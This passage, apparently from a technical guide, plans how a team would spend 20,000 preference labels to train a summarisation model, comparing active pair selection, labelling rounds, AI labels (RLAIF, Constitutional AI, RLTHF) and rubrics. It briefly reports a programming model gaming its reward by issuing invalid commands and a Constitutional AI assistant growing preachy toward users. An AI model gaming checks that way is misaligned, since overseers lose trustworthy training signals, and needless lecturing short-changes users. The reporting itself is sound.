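Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose pairs by how close the two responses' scores are as well as how uncertain the difference is. For each pair, they estimate the difference between the scores and its margin of error, then label the pair whose margin exceeds the size of the difference by the most. If one pair has a difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another has 0.2 ± 0.6, their method picks the second. A method based only on the margin would pick the first, although its better response is already clear.

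They tested their method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. It gave the most accurate reward models throughout. A method that spreads labels over as many different kinds of pair as possible did well early on but then stalled, since it took no account of the answers. Choosing the pairs with the closest scores improved accuracy slowly at first but nearly caught up. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses, the results again favoured their method, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

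This test favoured methods that look for near-ties, because Anthropic had already removed the noisiest pairs by leaving out every comparison in which the labeller expressed the weakest possible preference. The researchers trained only a linear output layer on top of a frozen model with 2 billion parameters, and they didn't train a policy.

In their simulation, choosing the closest pairs did much worse than every other method, including random choice. Of the 100 simulated pairs, 40 were close, and the two items in each of these differed in almost the same way. The method used most of its labels on those 40 pairs. If most of the summariser's near-ties differed only in punctuation, the reward model could similarly learn a lot about punctuation and very little about invented names.

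Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items of hidden quality. Their best method ran a tournament that paired items whose comparison had an uncertain result, again measured by $P(1-P)$. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. But with 2,500 comparisons of 100 items, each item appears in about 50. Most of the summariser's summaries appear in only one, because the labels have to cover thousands of posts. The result is therefore more relevant to ranking a few finished policies than to training a reward model.

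They also tried random pairs for the first part of the budget and a tournament for the rest. An even split worked best on average, but with about 550 comparisons this mixture did worse than random pairs analysed with the Bradley-Terry model, so the even split isn't a reliable rule.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect large gains from choosing carefully which responses to label. Wu and colleagues analysed a simple procedure that ignores uncertainty and has labellers compare one response from the current policy with one from the starting model. They proved that the total shortfall in the objective grows only logarithmically with the number of labels. Methods that seek out uncertain responses have a guarantee of the same order, and both approaches performed about equally well in simulations.

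The simple procedure works because a policy with a KL penalty always keeps some probability of sampling alternatives. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives every response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its starting probability. At $\beta = 1$ this factor is 37%, so the policy keeps exploring on its own. At $\beta = 0.05$ it is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which guarantees almost no exploration. Deliberate selection can therefore help more when the penalty is weak.

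According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing comparisons reported two- to fivefold gains in label efficiency, on a narrower range of prompts. Such gains would matter to a small team, but hardly any of the evidence comes from people labelling the chosen pairs. Chosen pairs may also take longer to judge. If a close comparison takes twice as long as a random one, halving the number of labels saves no money.

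### One batch, rounds or continuous updating

Label efficiency is only one consideration, since continuous updating also changes how the labellers work.

| | One batch | Periodic rounds | Continuous updating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label efficiency | Lowest in the DeepMind simulation | Better than one batch there, and supported by Anthropic's test with people | Highest in the simulation, untested there with people |
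| Computing | One reward model and one policy run | Both models retrained every round | Small updates, but 32 generated responses per label |
| Delay | None during policy training | Labellers may wait while the models train | Training waits for every batch of labels |
| Quality control | The team can check all labels before training | The team can check each round before using it | A bad label affects the policy within minutes |

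The delay between rounds is short enough to make a weekly schedule realistic. Meta ran 200 to 400 PPO updates of about 330 seconds each on its 70-billion-parameter model, or 18 to 37 hours in total. A small summariser needs less time on suitable hardware.

Continuous updating with 20,000 labels would take 313 batches of 64. If each batch took 30 minutes to come back, as human labels did in the 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues, the run would need 157 hours of labelling, or about 20 eight-hour days. Quality control is a larger problem, because that project also showed how hard it is to catch a poor labeller before the reward model has learned from their choices. The DeepMind experiment avoided this problem by using simulated labellers. Until someone repeats it with real ones, collecting human labels in rounds is the safer choice.

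### Dividing 20,000 labels

The following division keeps the earlier allowances for calibration, testing and the final comparison, and spreads the 15,200 training labels over three rounds.

| Use | Source of the summaries | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | Starting model | 1,000 |
| Training, round 1 | Starting model | 9,200 |
| Training, round 2 | Best of 16 from the starting model | 3,000 |
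| Training, round 3 | First trained policy | 3,000 |
| Test set, three labels per pair | Starting model and later policies | 3,000 |
| Final comparison | Final policy and starting model | 800 |

The first round is the largest because a reward model that has learned nothing can't improve the policy or choose useful pairs. Gao and colleagues' threshold corresponds to roughly 4,350 labels with 84% accuracy. With 9,200 labels, the team can train one reward model on each half, each just above that threshold. Bai and colleagues used such a split to study over-optimisation. They trained a policy on one half's reward model and also scored it with the other's, and the two models' scores began to diverge after about 150,000 training episodes. The team can do the same in a trial run to find a safe stopping distance, then train the real policy on a reward model trained on all 9,200 labels. This check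 replaces the separate 5,000-pair reward model suggested earlier for a single long run.

Round 2 copies Anthropic's middle step. It can begin as soon as the first reward model is ready, so the labellers have work while the first policy trains. This is useful under a six-week contract that the buyer can't easily pause.

In rounds 2 and 3, about 1,000 of the 3,000 pairs should compare a summary from the new source with one from the previous source. A thousand comparisons have an 80% chance of detecting a 54.4% to 45.6% preference, so these labels replace both the best-of-n trial and most of the 1,200 comparisons set aside for monitoring. Another 1,000 should be random pairs from the new source. The last 1,000 can be the pairs on which a set of small heads disagrees most.

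The random pairs are needed because the heads, like the members of any ensemble, won't disagree where they all make the same mistake. Random pairs also give an unbiased measure of accuracy, so before adding them to the training data, the team should check how often the current reward model predicts the new labels.

This check can also change the plan. If the reward model agrees with labellers on the first trained policy's pairs about as often as labellers agree with each other, more labels from that policy will add little, and the team can use the rest of round 3 for harder posts or a larger final comparison. If the model's accuracy has dropped well below that rate, the team should stop policy training earlier and shift labelling from the chosen pairs to random ones.

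Labelling the new policy's responses is the best supported part of this plan, because the evidence includes Anthropic's controlled comparison with people as well as simulations. The size of the first round comes from a simulated threshold and a rough conversion for noisy labels. Three rounds is a reasonable number because the gains in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* began to level off after three, but that study also used a reward model in place of people. The DeepMind experiment can't be used to choose the number of rounds for this budget, because its periodic version collected 25,600 labels before any retraining. The equal division within the later rounds is a judgment that no experiment has tested. It limits the chosen pairs to 2,000 labels, so the team will lose very little if choosing them turns out to be no better than picking at random.

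## Using AI labels and automatic checks in place of human labels

In the plan above, people make all 20,000 judgments. A language model can also read a post and choose between two summaries, and researchers call its choice an *AI label*. The reward model already replaces people in rating most responses, and AI labels can replace them in providing the data that trains it. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

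### Having a language model compare two summaries

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of AI and human labels, and was done partly on the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had used. The researchers gave Google's PaLM 2 rating instructions, a post and two summaries, and asked it to explain which summary was better. They then used the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2" as the label. If "1" got 60%, the first summary's label was 0.6 rather than 1.

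The order of the summaries affected the model's choice. When the researchers swapped them, the largest version of PaLM 2 picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. To correct for this, they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a model gives 80% to whichever summary comes first, the average is 50%, which makes the label uninformative but harmless.

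The table compares AI and human labels on price and results. The 2026 prices come from Lambert, and the rest from Lee and colleagues, who had people judge the finished policies.

| | AI labels | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per label, 2023 | $0.06 | $0.67 |
| Price per label, 2026 | Under $0.01 | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices, summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
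| Policy's summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

At 2023 prices, 20,000 labels would cost $1,200 from a model and $13,400 from people. At 2026 prices, they would cost less than $200 from a model and at least $20,000 from people. The 2023 estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labelling.

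In direct comparisons, people preferred the two summarisation policies equally often. PaLM 2's labels matched human choices on summaries 78% of the time, and the researchers compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people. But they had kept only the pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, which are easier to label.

The policies tied even though the reward model trained on AI labels was five points less accurate. In another test, collecting the AI labels with a simpler prompt produced a more accurate reward model (77.9%), but people preferred its policy to the original RLAIF policy only 41% of the time. This is one more reason to judge labels by the policy they produce, though the test compared only two policies.

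Examples of good judgments don't always help an AI labeller. Adding eight examples to the prompt lowered PaLM 2's agreement with people on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also gives its AI labellers up to eight examples, but retrieves them from its human-verified set to suit each pair being labelled.

### Scoring every episode with a language model

If an AI judge costs little to run, it can rate every response during training, with no need for a reward model. Lee and colleagues had the smallest PaLM 2 model score each summary from 1 to 10 and used the probability-weighted average as the reward. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time (56% after correcting for length) over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge's labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model loses some of the judge's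 information and becomes out of date as the policy changes.

Having a large commercial model rate 2 million episodes at just under a cent each would cost nearly $20,000, about 100 times as much as 20,000 AI labels. Training a reward model on AI labels therefore still saves money, unless the team can run a small judge on its own computers.

### Principles in place of examples

AI labels for training chat assistants date back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without collecting human labels for harmfulness. The researchers wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. Under one principle, the better response is the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

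The method has two stages. First, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each request, and another model chooses between them according to a principle. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and then use it for reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF.

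When the AI judge reasoned in writing before labeling, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% label corresponds to a score difference of 4.6 between the two responses, while a 60% label corresponds to only 0.41.

Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmfulness labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. However, the comparison favoured the new method because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. They had collected the older labels without that instruction, and those labels probably rewarded evasive answers.

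Training for too long made the assistant preachy. It began telling people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same change would have required new instructions for the labellers and another round of labelling.

The method still needed a lot of human work. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People had written 42,496 of the harmful requests, and crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models. The principles replaced human labels only for harmlessness, and the researchers say they chose the principles in an ad hoc way.

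### Written reasoning and rubrics

According to Lambert, AI judges now commonly explain their reasoning before choosing a response. Researchers call a reward model that works this way *generative*, because it writes text instead of only producing a number. Some of these models write their own principles for each prompt and then score the response against them.

How much reasoning helps depends on the task. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it raised agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5% with a basic prompt, but it slightly lowered agreement on harmlessness when the prompt contained detailed instructions and examples. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging their verdicts made agreement worse. The *R-Align* results suggested that written reasoning also has to be checked. People then have to judge explanations, which takes longer than judging choices.

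A *rubric* splits the judgment into a list of criteria for one prompt, usually weighted, and a language model decides which criteria a response meets. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, and looser principles, such as clear and engaging writing.

For one of the summariser's posts, a rubric might give 5 points for saying correctly who left whom, 5 for adding no invented facts, 4 for including the writer's question and 1 for brevity. A summary whose only fault is omitting the question would score 11 out of 15, one point more than a summary whose only fault is an invented fact. If the team thinks an invented fact is much worse, the policy will learn the wrong trade-off from these weights. The policy also gets no reward for doing well on anything the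 rubric leaves out.

Unlike a preference label, a rubric can be used to score any new response to its prompt, so it doesn't go out of date when the policy changes. But each prompt needs its own rubric. A language model can write it. In one science example that Lambert reproduces, the model is given the question and an ideal answer, and it produces 7 to 20 weighted criteria. People still have to supply or check the ideal answers, which is much the same job the content marketer did for Mercor.

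### Automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the judge. It compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs the code against tests, and the policy trains directly on the result, without preference labels. Lanchantin and colleagues used this method in their mathematics runs.

The same checks can also produce preference pairs. Lambert describes two methods. One pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. The other has a model answer a prompt with and without a constraint, such as starting every sentence with the letter g, and the answer that follows the constraint becomes the preferred one.

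People still have to write the reference answers and tests, and look for ways a model could pass the checks without doing the task. Cursor's programming model, for example, avoided a negative reward by issuing invalid commands. A program can't check a summary by matching it to a reference answer. It could check the summary's length and whether every name in it appears in the post, but a summary that swaps the roles of the two people in the post would still pass.

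Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, tried to train on open-ended requests with neither labels nor an answer to check. Their reward for each token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is a separate language model and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The policy gets a high reward for text that the other model finds unsurprising. In comparisons judged by two language models, the trained policies beat their starting models, with win rates from 52.5% to 71.4%.

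Gorbett and Shirazi say that their method matches DPO, but their policy won only 44% of direct comparisons with a DPO policy from the same starting model, counting ties as half. That is clearly below half, given 805 prompts. Using a second model with random weights still produced a policy that won 55.8% of comparisons with the starting model, so part of the gain didn't come from judging quality. The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Unsurprising text can also be wrong, and Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that longer training might make the policy imitate the other model's style.

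### RLTHF: sending probable mistakes to people

A team can combine AI and human labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label everything and people correct its probable mistakes. They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF chat data and on the Reddit summaries.

GPT-4o first labels every pair, following a description of the task and criteria for a good response. A reward model then trains on these labels and scores both responses in each pair. The researchers subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and sort the pairs from the largest difference to the smallest. A large positive difference means the label fits the pattern in the other labels, so it is probably right. A difference that is near zero or negative suggests a hard pair or a labeling mistake.

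The sorted differences form a curve whose slope changes sharply at two points, which the method uses to divide the pairs. If the first point is at a difference of 2, pairs above 2 keep their AI labels. Below −2, the reward model's scores contradict GPT-4o's labels so strongly that the method reverses the labels without human review. People start labelling at −2, among the pairs where the disagreement is weaker.

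The next reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels that seem most reliable. Each human label appears four times in the training data, because a few thousand corrections would otherwise have little effect among many more AI labels. Early rounds leave out most of the doubtful AI labels, and later rounds include more of them as the reward model improves. The cycle then repeats with new scores and new pairs for people to judge.

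In a test that started from labels by the smaller GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Most of that gain disappeared without human labels (75.7%), or with human labels but no repetition or filtering (75.8%). Collecting the human labels over several rounds beat collecting them all at once by up to 4.2 points, though the researchers think two batches may be enough.

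Combining GPT-4o's labels with human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and doing the same with human labels for 7% of the Reddit summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used the final reward model to label each full dataset and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The table gives the policy's win rate against its starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

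| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as published | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

AI labels alone were nearly as good as human labels for summaries, as they had been in 2023, but not for chat. RLTHF did better than full human labelling on both datasets. Its lead over the cleaned human labels was only two or three points, which could be partly due to variation between training runs.

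### What the RLTHF benchmark counts as truth

The accuracy figures depend on the cleaned labels in the last row. To make them, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that contradicted the model's prediction (25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit data). They treated the resulting labels as correct in every experiment. When the method called for a human label, they looked up the cleaned label instead of collecting a new one.

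This makes the task easier than it would be with real labellers. The cleaning had already removed the human choices that are hardest for a reward model to fit, while RLTHF sends people the pairs that are hardest for its reward model. Real labellers would probably disagree about many of these pairs, and each of their mistakes would enter the training data four times. The cleaning also used every human label in the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that 6% or 7% of them would have been enough without the rest. The researchers defend the cleaning by pointing out that DPO produced better policies with the cleaned labels than with the original ones, but another language model judged those policies.

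The percentages also understate the human work. The datasets have about 161,000 and 93,000 training pairs, so 6% and 7% come to roughly 9,700 and 6,500 human judgments. The researchers ran the correction rounds on only a quarter of each dataset, and people labelled about one in four pairs in that quarter. Using an eighth of the data gave less accurate reward models. An eighth of the Reddit data is about 11,600 pairs, not far below the summariser's 15,200, so human labels for 7% of the summariser's pairs, or about 1,060, probably wouldn't be enough.

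### Finding errors that fit the pattern

Like other methods that look for conflicts between labels and a reward model's scores, RLTHF can miss a consistent bias in GPT-4o's labels, such as a preference for longer summaries. Xu and colleagues do ask humans to judge a sample of the pairs whose labels look most reliable, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which would be at most 15 pairs for the summariser.

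People can measure this kind of error by judging a random sample. Suppose an AI judge compares two policies on 10,000 posts and prefers the new one 62% of the time. People judge 400 of the same posts and prefer the new policy in 54% of them, while the AI judge preferred it in 61% of those 400. The AI judge therefore favours the new policy by about 7 points too much, and subtracting this from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 55%. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*.

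The correction saves only a modest share of human judgments. If the AI judge agrees with people 78% of the time and each policy wins about half the comparisons, their choices have a correlation of 0.56. Even with unlimited AI labels and the best weighting, reaching the same precision then takes 1 − 0.56², or 69%, as many human judgments as using human labels alone. The summariser's final test would need about 550 human comparisons instead of 800. *ABC-Align* (2026) cites a proof that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the human labels needed by more than half.

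Several training methods from 2026 use human labels to correct bias in AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as biased observations of human preferences and removes the bias with a smaller set of human labels. *DeDPO* (2026) applies such a correction to image-generation models and reports results as good as or better than those from full human labelling. *ABC-Align* reports its largest advantage where trusted labels are scarcest. All three methods need accurate human labels, because adding more AI labels can't average out an error that the AI labels share.

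The summariser's team could use both approaches. An AI judge could label all 15,200 training pairs for less than $152. People could then label 1,500 randomly chosen pairs to measure the judge's biases, plus the 3,000 for which the reward model's predictions are least certain. This would save 10,700 human labels. The team should still use human labels for the test set and most of the final comparison, since an AI judge whose labels helped train the policy might also overrate it.

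### Agreement and correctness

Lambert describes human labels as noisy, and AI labels as consistent but more biased. Consistency makes AI labels easy to learn from, but it can also lead people to trust them too much. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), three more AI judges relabelled 2,400 responses to legal questions. The direction of the preference stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%. The choice of judge therefore mattered little, but language models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and a lawyer might disagree with all of them.

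The worry is greatest when the judge and the policy are the same model. Several studies have found that language models prefer their own responses to those of other models. But a model can still learn from its own judgments. When Lee and colleagues used the starting policy to score helpful dialogue, people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. A judge doesn't have to write better than the policy if it can recognise which of the policy's responses is better. However, it can't correct the policy's mistakes if it makes the same ones when judging, so using a judge from another developer is a sensible precaution only if that judge makes different mistakes.

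Agreement with ordinary labellers is also an ambiguous measure of how good an AI judge is. Assuming independent errors, a judge that matches labellers 78% of the time would be right about 91% of the time if the labellers are right 84% of the time, but only about 81% of the time if they are right 95% of the time, as they might be on easy pairs. If labellers reward copied sentences, as they did in 2019, a judge that matched them perfectly would do the same. The project lead's labels are a better standard for the summariser. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend carefully trained human experts.

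### Where laboratories still use people

Laboratories publish little about how they divide preference labeling between humans and AI, and Lambert writes that the balance in the latest models is unknown. NVIDIA has been more open than most. According to Lambert, the reports on its Llama-Nemotron, Nemotron-Cascade and Nemotron Nano 3 models describe using both human comparisons, bought from Scale AI, and feedback from language models. The company's published human labels cover general conversation, science, code and several languages.

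Other developers collect judgments from their users, as OpenAI did for its GPT-4o update of April 2025 and Cursor was still doing in 2026. To teach models rules of conduct, developers rely more on written documents. Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution, and OpenAI has trained reasoning models to consult its safety policies.

According to Lambert, human effort apart from preference labels goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks that are hard for the best models. Companies still regard their human data as an important technical advantage, which may be one reason they say so little about it. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI labels and expects larger projects to add human labels later. One possible reason is finer control over a model's behaviour and personality in a real product, but he notes that nobody has studied whether human labels provide it.
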